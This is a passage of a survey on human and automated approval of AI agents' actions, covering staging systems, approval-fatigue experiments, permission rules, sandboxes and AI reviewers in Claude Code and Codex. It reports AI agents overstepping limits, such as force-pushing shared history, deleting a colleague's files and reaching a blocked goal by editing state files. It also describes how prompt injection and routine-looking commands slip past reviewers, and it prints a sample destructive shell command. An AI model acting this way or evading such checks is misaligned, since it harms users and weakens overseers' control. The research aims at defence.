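*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines a private copy of local files with an outbox for external effects such as emails, which a filesystem can't stage. Messages and service calls wait in the outbox while the agent works, and Cordon checks the whole task before releasing any of them.

Checking the whole task also catches dangerous combinations of calls. If an agent summarises logs that contain a secret key and posts the summary to a team chat, Cordon records that the summary came from the logs, so it can stop the post even if the summary doesn't contain the key word for word.

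Chen and colleagues tested Cordon and their own imitations of existing defences on 45 risky workflows. The imitations stopped 14 before any harm took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so the perfect score mainly shows that the design works as intended. On samples from two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

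When approvals were granted, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, an increase of about 23%. A preset policy answered the requests, so waiting for a person would probably add much more time. Rolling back took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume work in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command left stray files behind and failed in all 15 trials.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compares holding an email back with trying to repair the damage after it is sent. The Atomix system runs reversible actions, such as refundable bookings, immediately and cancels them if the task fails. It holds irreversible actions until the task commits. The researchers ran 500 trials in which a failure, timeout or veto meant that an email should not go out.

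| Method | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensate afterwards | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and run again | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not reach zero by blocking everything. Two older methods also reached zero, but they needed more code for each tool. The 300 emails in the fourth row show how much the protection depends on step 1, since one wrong label on the email tool removed most of it, whatever the model did.

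Returning to a checkpoint failed because the agent repeated calls that had already taken effect. *AgentRewind* (2026) avoids this by replaying the recorded results of earlier calls instead of making the calls again. This prevents the agent from sending a customer the same email twice, for example, but it doesn't undo the first email.

*Planarian* (2026) takes a snapshot of an agent's sandbox after every tool call, which added 1% to the running time of one set of tasks and under 3% to that of another. Full snapshots added 20% and 59%. For local files, then, speed is no longer much of a reason to leave out an undo feature.

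### Reads that leak data

Rolling back a task restores its files, but any secret the agent has already read is still in the model's prompt, and a later message or web request can leak it.

YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads files outside its project, unless the user has already set a rule for those files. This interrupts the task, and the user may not know at that point why the agent needs the file.

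Waghmare and Sufi instead tighten the rules once an agent has read any data. Every call that could send something out then needs approval, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful call. It would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for the rule about writes. It would have paused the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since a web address can contain stolen data.

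This protection added only nine approvals across the 1,209 ordinary runs. But an agent that researches topics on the web would have to stop for approval at almost every page. The support agent avoids this problem because it has no web tool and can look up only the sender's own orders.

### Conversations that cannot wait

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. When the available time is shorter than the review time, nobody can approve each action. A customer in a live chat, for example, won't wait for someone to review every sentence. The company must then either let the agent act without approval or not automate the action.

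The shop could let the agent reply immediately but hold actions such as refunds until staff approve them. The agent would use prepared replies, as it could by email, and tell the customer that staff will confirm any refund in the morning. Customers would wait longer for their money. Later approval would not stop a freely written answer from misleading someone as soon as it was sent.

Staging also limits what the agent can learn as it works. When Atomix holds an email, the agent receives a notice that the email is queued. The agent can't ask a supplier a question and use the answer in the same task, because the supplier hasn't received the question yet.

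### Approved actions that turn out differently

An approval tied to exact parameters prevents the agent from changing details such as an amount afterwards, but the approved command may still have side effects that its text doesn't show. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) found that tying approvals to the exact call, session and agent stops some mismatches, but not this kind.

Running the command in a private copy first lets people approve its effects instead of its text. This works only for tools whose effects the software can observe. Cordon either blocks a tool it can't observe, which leaves the agent without some useful tools, or records that the tool acted outside its control, which gives up the guarantee that people approve effects before they happen.

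The approver may also need to know how an action relates to earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected note gets the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The request to send that file to the auditor looks fine because the tool and the recipient are both permitted.

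The system tracks where each file came from and shows the approver that the attachment contains material built from raw invoice rows. It checks again if the details change after the review. It can also use this tracking to block actions without a person. In this mode, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 5.0% of attacked runs, down from 43.3%. That agent completed 100 of 120 ordinary tasks (83.3%), down from 104. When the system's records were incomplete, it blocked more legitimate work, and completion fell to 76.7%.

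The data behind an action can also change between preparation and approval. Suppose a colleague refunds order 4310 by hand at 7:30, and the supervisor approves the agent's refund at 8:12. The shop would pay twice unless the component that makes the payment checks the order again first. Atomix cancels a task if the data it relied on has changed, so someone has to prepare and approve it again.

One approved action can also succeed while a related one fails, as when the refund goes through but the reply announcing it doesn't. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the tools can make two unrelated outside services succeed or fail together. Atomix retries and then reports which actions went through and which didn't, so a person has to complete the rest.

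### A queue nobody answers at night

Approval requests that arrive at night may go unanswered. If the system treats a lack of response as approval, an attacker only has to wait. When a request times out, YoloFS refuses it and Cordon rolls back the task.

Refusing is safe, but a refused request for access to a file may stop the whole task, so the user returns in the morning to find nothing done. The support agent is less affected because its 12 external effects come at the end of separate tickets. It can queue each one and move on to the next customer, and the queue can stay open until staff arrive. The approval's half-hour limit starts only when somebody grants it.

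Customers still wait up to eight hours. The shop could pay somebody to be on call, but that may mean waking them for a $15 refund. Or it could approve small refunds in advance, say up to $20 each and $100 a night. If three of the four refunds were that small, they would go out at once, leaving nine approvals for the morning. The shop would then risk losing up to $100 a night on refunds that nobody had checked.

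## Experiments on people who approve agents' actions

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions helps only if that person refuses the harmful ones. Frequent requests make refusal less likely. People stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Experience with older software gave reason to expect this. Hossain and colleagues recount that people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs without much thought, and that the effectiveness of browser security warnings depended strongly on their design.

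### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment on people who approve agents' actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's automated reviewer on the same commands.

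The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
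| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the reviewer could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone.

The testers blocked only 5.2% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognise, which makes a person less useful as a second check.

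Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result, because even early in a session they blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with.

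### Limits of the comparison

The setting probably made the testers look worse than developers would at work. They were in an environment the vendor had set up for the study, so they had no stake in the code. A developer has a much stronger reason to refuse a command that would delete their own company's database. Testers could also have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad would happen in the study.

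The test also included only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't say how many routine commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions. The test commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% may not apply to commands whose danger is less obvious.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. Willison also points out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands, and describes an attack that seems hard for any version of auto mode to stop because the malicious command looks like ordinary setup work. In this attack, a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before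 running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals data. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This is compatible with the experiment, because an engineer examining one important change to a familiar system is in a different position from a tester answering a fiftieth prompt. But the experiment provides no evidence that the engineer would do well.

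### Fewer requests

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity. Each request beyond that lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. Software gives each of 125 coding actions a risk score and sends the actions that score above a threshold to the reviewer.

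For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, sending every action for review let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only 64% of actions let through 42%. The software wrongly allowed some dangerous actions itself, but the reviewer missed fewer of the rest. An attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many routine ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 routine actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 routine actions.

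As Turan acknowledges, these results follow from the assumed fatigue, and there was still no study of real reviewers in June 2026. Anthropic's figures, published two months later, also show a decline, but from a much lower starting point. Turan's fresh reviewer catches everything, while Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early on. If that rate held elsewhere, asking reviewers less often would prevent a further decline, but they would still approve most dangerous commands.

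People may also approve agents' work more readily after months of reviewing it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people didn't rise over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

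The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their code was reasonable. Yu and colleagues think habit is the better explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), acknowledges that the change in behaviour may be small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

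A system can also replace many small requests with one larger one. Anthropic reports that in real use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also avoid repeated requests by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this approach in August 2026 in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Yan preregistered the experiment, recording the planned analysis before collecting the data.

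The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as adding $12 travel insurance, reading the user's bank transactions or announcing the user's trip in public. Each participant used one of three arrangements:

- Step-by-step approval. The participant allowed or denied every action.
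- Automated review. A model allowed eight actions and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions.
- User-written rules. Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

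| | Step by step | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, participants with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each step (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than those with automated review (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the required actions under all three arrangements. The rules reduced the number of requests but didn't reliably save time in this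 short session.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, so the rules decided little in advance. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this arrangement, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where "never" would have stopped all the overreach without blocking anything the tasks required, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask".

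Some participants then went against their earlier answers. Before the task, participants had said what the assistant should do in several example situations. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to an example and later received a request for the matching action. Participants approved the request in 24 of those cases.

Fatigue doesn't explain the high approval rate among people who wrote their own rules, since they received fewer requests than people who were asked to approve every step. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already taken precautions, but Yan's data can't show this. The approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because people who chose "never" received no requests. Participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, so their impressions would not have revealed the weaker protection.

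The automated reviewer identified all seven overreach actions, but people then approved nearly half of them. If the reviewer had blocked all ten actions it classed as uncertain instead of referring them to people, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions that the tasks required, including a $35 ride to the airport. Leaving the final decision to a person avoids such mistakes but gives up much of the protection.

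Some of the approvals may not have been errors. Most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which Yan counts as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but a user who approves the call has arguably authorised it. That argument is less convincing for reading private messages, which 17 of the 23 people with an "ask" rule approved, although nobody's real messages were at risk. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing participants later and did not assign them randomly, though an analysis without them gave a similar result.

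For the overnight support agent, an "ask" rule on refunds would only postpone the decision until morning. The $100 limit on each refund works more like a "never" rule, because a supervisor can't approve a larger refund by clicking too quickly.

### Requests that show the consequences

A person may approve a harmful action because the request doesn't show why the action is harmful. Hossain and colleagues tested this with the system that tracks where files came from, which can reveal that an innocent-looking attachment contains forbidden invoice data. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which would have broken the user's instructions.

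The first interface showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and described their combined effect, for example that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows". It didn't show the volunteer whether this broke the instructions.

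| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. The adjusted difference between the last two interfaces was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the consequence display, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 against it. With either interface, volunteers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for such cases and that a diagram might work better. They hadn't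 preregistered their analysis.

Volunteers took twice as long with the consequence display as with the short description, and rated the work considerably more demanding. They also refused 14.2% of legitimate requests, compared with 8.3% for the short description. A fuller display is therefore practical only if the system asks about few actions, such as the support agent's 12 irreversible ones a night instead of all 300 tool calls.

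It may also help less when harmful requests are rare. With the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers blocked. The tasks were different, but unsafe requests were also more frequent for the volunteers. On average, half the requests they saw were unsafe, while each tester saw one unsafe request in a whole session. A supervisor who sees one bad refund a month is in a situation more like the testers'.

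Deployed products rarely provide this much information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in these products show a raw command on a single line. Richer previews mainly accompany less common requests, such as approving a file edit or a whole plan. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running each command once in a snapshot of the workspace and judging a report of its effects. The system makes the decision in that design, so it is still unknown whether people would judge better with such a report.

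### Warnings that people can act on

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice when an agent is working against them. The 303 participants did everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised, for instance by hiding a note in a CV so that the agent ranked the applicant too highly. With only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed, or thought they might have noticed, something unusual. A small reminder beside each answer raised this to 20.0%, and a dialog that interrupted the work at a suspicious answer raised it to 25.0%.

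The interruption helped most when people could easily check the result. In a web search task, the share who noticed rose from 9.8% with the disclaimer to 50% with the dialog. In an email task, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%, because checking whether the messages were genuine took much more effort.

Technical experts did no better than other participants. People who received more active warnings but missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". The exact percentages should be read with some caution, because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people but reports its main results for groups of 183, 60 and 60.

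In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 36 people who supervised a coding agent. Participants readily recognised faulty code when it visibly failed a check, but they often missed silent faults when the checks passed, while remaining highly confident. Many tested the code with generic tests that couldn't have exposed the fault, and some found evidence of the fault but misread it. Requiring supervisors to test the agent's work would not have been enough to solve this, because they also need a test that fails when the work is wrong.

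### The moment of asking

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether checking an agent's work during a task works better than checking only at the end. Most agents they reviewed let users confirm the result only at the end. Their software estimates how likely the agent is to make a mistake at each step, how long a person needs to check and diagnose the work, and how long the agent needs to redo it. It places checkpoints where they minimise the expected total time.

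In an experiment with 48 people, these checkpoints reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check took 38% less time on average, because people had fewer steps to consider.

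The agents made ordinary mistakes, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item, and could always redo the work. The experiment therefore shows that early checks save time, not that they lead people to refuse harmful actions more often. Irreversible actions still need approval beforehand, however late in the task they come, but an early check can stop a misunderstanding from spreading. For example, the shop could have the agent draft two or three ticket replies before the evening staff leave, so that the staff can correct a misread refund rule before it affects the whole night's work.

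### Which features matter

Results depended most on who decided whether to approve an action. Anthropic's reviewer far outperformed its testers, and Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a reviewer had referred to them. But Yan's reviewer made one fixed set of decisions about 18 invented actions, and nobody has repeated Anthropic's comparison with developers working on their own systems.

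People also refused more unsafe actions when the approval request showed the original instructions and what the agent had already done, and they noticed more problems when checking was easy. The value of a one-sentence summary of an action's consequence is still uncertain. The effect of a wrong summary is also uncertain, because Hossain and colleagues showed people only correct ones. They recommend testing whether reviewers would catch a false one.

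The evidence on the number of requests is more indirect. Testers blocked actions less often as prompts accumulated, but none of these experiments randomly assigned people either a dozen requests or several hundred and compared how many harmful actions each group stopped. Zhou and colleagues studied the timing of requests but measured speed and preference, so the effect of timing on safety remains unknown.

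Several proposed remedies for fatigue also need testing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks and planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether they catch them. Yu and colleagues also propose that a second person inspect some of the work after a long run of approvals. The shop could easily test planted errors by adding a fake bad refund, which the payment software would never pay, to the morning queue each week. If the supervisor keeps approving these refunds, the shop will know that its protection comes from the refund limits, not the supervisor.

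## Usage records: permissions and automated review in deployed coding agents

Usage records cover developers working on their own projects, whereas the experiments on approval put people in staged settings where a bad decision had no consequences for them. The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell coding agents and choose what to publish.

### Approval in everyday use

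In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in March. It did not say whether users had become less careful or the agent's requests had become more sensible.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would also approve most prompts. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, a higher share than people do. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives better evidence.

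Users reject plans much more often, at 39%, perhaps because plans concern decisions they still make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Approving each command requires users to review decisions about how to do the work, which they have mostly left to the agent.

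Users also review less as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, new users turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who have reached 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Anthropic reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so many seem to have switched from approving steps to watching for trouble, which offers no protection when the agent runs unattended.

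### Ways around the prompts

Claude Code users can write a rule that allows certain shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. They can also turn the checks off. Anthropic's figures show that both are common:

| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allowed every shell command | 5% |
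| Allowed everything for a language such as Python | Another 43% |
| Bypassed the checks at least once, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Started with the checks bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

The figures for rules date from June 2026, when the share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. The 5% and 43% seem to be shares of all active command-line users. If so, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

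Bypassing the checks is less risky in an isolated container that holds nothing valuable. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 25% of sessions ran in one.

### What "allow Python" allows

The rule `Bash(python:*)` lets Claude Code run any shell command that begins with `python`, without asking. A developer who writes it probably wants to stop approving the project's own test scripts. But Python is a general-purpose programming language, and a command can contain a whole program:

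```
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('/home/alex/photos')"
```

This command deletes a folder of photos. Another command that matches the same rule could read the developer's stored passwords and send them to a stranger, or start a shell and run a command the developer has never allowed. The rule checks only the first word of a command, so outside a sandbox it raises the worst case, W(P), to nearly everything the developer's account can do.

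OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks turned off.

Software can suggest narrower rules. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how OpenCode does this. When a user clicks "always allow", OpenCode uses a list of about 130 commands to decide how many words of the command to keep in the rule. Approving a commit, which saves a version of the code, creates the rule `git commit *` and leaves other Git commands restricted.

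Even a narrow rule can allow too much. For commands that begin with `npm run`, OpenCode keeps the first three words in the rule, which might then be `npm run test *`. That command runs whatever script the project has named "test", so an agent that can edit the project can change what the rule allows. Anthropic treats rules for this kind of command as permission to run arbitrary code.

### Sandboxing and the number of prompts

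A sandbox can remove permission prompts without anyone having to judge the commands. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had reduced these prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces these limits on every program that a command starts, so a Python script can't get around them. Claude Code then asks the user for permission only when a command needs something outside the limits. Anthropic stresses that both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, an agent could send out any secret it can read, and without the file limit, it could tamper with the system to regain network access.

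OpenAI's figures suggest a similar effect. Trębacz and colleagues report what they call an illustrative snapshot of internal use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside Codex's sandbox and needed no approval. Neither company reports whether people read the remaining approval prompts more carefully, which would be the main safety benefit of having fewer.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a safer alternative to turning off permission prompts. The launch note, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended running it in an isolated environment. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while non-interactive runs started in manual mode.

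Anthropic describes three steps for deciding on a tool call:

1. Fixed rules. Software allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and anything that the user's own rules cover. While auto mode is on, it ignores rules as broad as `Bash(python:*)`.
2. Edits inside the project. Claude can change files in the project folder without review, because developers can usually inspect and undo such changes with version control.
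3. Automated review. Other calls, including shell commands and web requests, go to a second model. A quick filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer, and removes tool results because they can contain injected instructions. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", the reviewer never reads the file, but it receives the agent's command, which the user never requested.

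Anthropic also found that the reviewer caught less overreach when its input included explanations and tool results. A version that received only tool calls missed the least overreach, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, a reviewer that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

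When the reviewer blocks a call, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user. In a non-interactive run, there is no user to prompt, so Claude Code ends the process.

### Errors that Anthropic measured

In March, Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls from employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

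| | Real actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full reviewer | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check reduced wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40 but let through more harmful actions. That trade makes sense for developers who would otherwise turn the prompts off. A company running an agent overnight with access to payments might prefer the quick filter, since a wrongful block may only delay its work.

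There were only 52 cases of overreach, so the true miss rate for similar cases could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated consent to something related as consent to the action itself. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The request for a cleanup did not authorise overwriting that history. In the online shop, a reviewer could make the same mistake if a supervisor wrote "sort out the customer with the late parcel" and the agent refunded the customer's last five orders.

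Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. It has since improved the reviewer in other ways, for instance by showing it whether a command would discard unsaved work. In tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, such changes reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

### Flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

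About 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison doesn't establish that auto mode prevented the harm, because it includes only sessions that the safety systems had flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if blocked commands made a session more likely to be flagged. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

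Users also chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Those who tried auto mode early may have been more skilled, or may have kept it for safer projects, and the comparison would then overstate its benefit. If they used it for long, risky tasks, the comparison would understate its benefit. The model that graded the sessions could also have made mistakes, perhaps the same ones as the reviewer. If both treated a vague request as permission, neither would count the result as unrequested harm.

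Assigning users to a mode at random and counting harm across all their sessions would give a much clearer answer. Anthropic could have done this when it changed the default, but it has published no such comparison.

### Permission modes in Codex

Codex has separate settings for what a command can reach and for who decides when it needs more. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the combinations, of which these are the main ones:

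| Mode | What Codex can do without approval | Who decides on anything more |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files | The user |
| Ask for approval | Read files, and edit and run commands in the project folder, without network access | The user |
| Auto-review | The same | A reviewer agent |
| Never ask, with the sandbox on | The same | Nobody; Codex has to manage within the sandbox |
| Full access | Anything the user's account can do | Nobody |

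OpenAI's permissions guide recommends asking for approval for most tasks. In the desktop app, users have to turn on Auto-review or full access in the settings before they can select that option. Anthropic, by contrast, now turns on its automated reviewer by default in new interactive sessions.

Auto mode reviews most shell commands, whether or not the user has set up a sandbox, while Auto-review handles only requests to leave Codex's sandbox and calls to outside tools that need approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because turning it on doesn't widen the sandbox, though approved commands can still run outside it.

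In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 of the 10,000 actions went to Auto-review. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone all 720 times, so Trębacz and colleagues say Codex now stops roughly 200 times less often.

In tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. It refused 90.2% of all injections, including those that tried to delete or alter data. OpenAI says that most of the extra misses in this broader set were not serious enough to block.

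Auto-review missed 9.7% of overreach and auto mode missed 17%, but these rates aren't directly comparable because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. In the Trajectory Labs tests of prompt injection, the agent with auto mode did better.

### Independent tests with vague requests

Researchers outside the companies have found far higher error rates on requests that don't state the limits of the task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 such requests, for jobs like restarting services and deleting old files. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

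Part of the problem was that the reviewer never receives edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. When the usual command for deleting old files was missing, agents often edited the files that record the system's state, with much the same effect. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised calls it did receive and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. The researchers attribute the difference between their result and Anthropic's 17% to their deliberately difficult requests, and don't see the two results as contradictory.

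*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November test of the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, using the same requests. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. They blocked out-of-scope and authorised actions at about the same rate, so there was no clear sign that they could tell the two apart.

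But the reviewers often lacked the information they needed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent chose a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved the deletion. When the researchers added that only the user's own files could be deleted, the reviewer blocked the same action.

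They then added a sentence to every request stating which objects the agent could change, and had the reviewers judge the recorded actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% to 8% | 42% to 2% |
| Codex | 92% to 20–26% | 10% to 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% to 20% | 29% to 2% |

Stronger models didn't reliably help without this sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to reduce Claude Code's misses from ten to one, but only because it refused to answer in the slower check and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. In another set of tasks, Opus 5.5 wrongly blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23.

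Some of the remaining errors came from the reviewer's policy. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the effect was small or reversible. These approvals are consistent with OpenAI's published policy, which requires clear authorisation only for high-risk actions.

Under Anthropic's instructions, the reviewer should have blocked many of these actions. Anthropic instructs it to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and gives "clean up my branches" as an example of a request that doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch.

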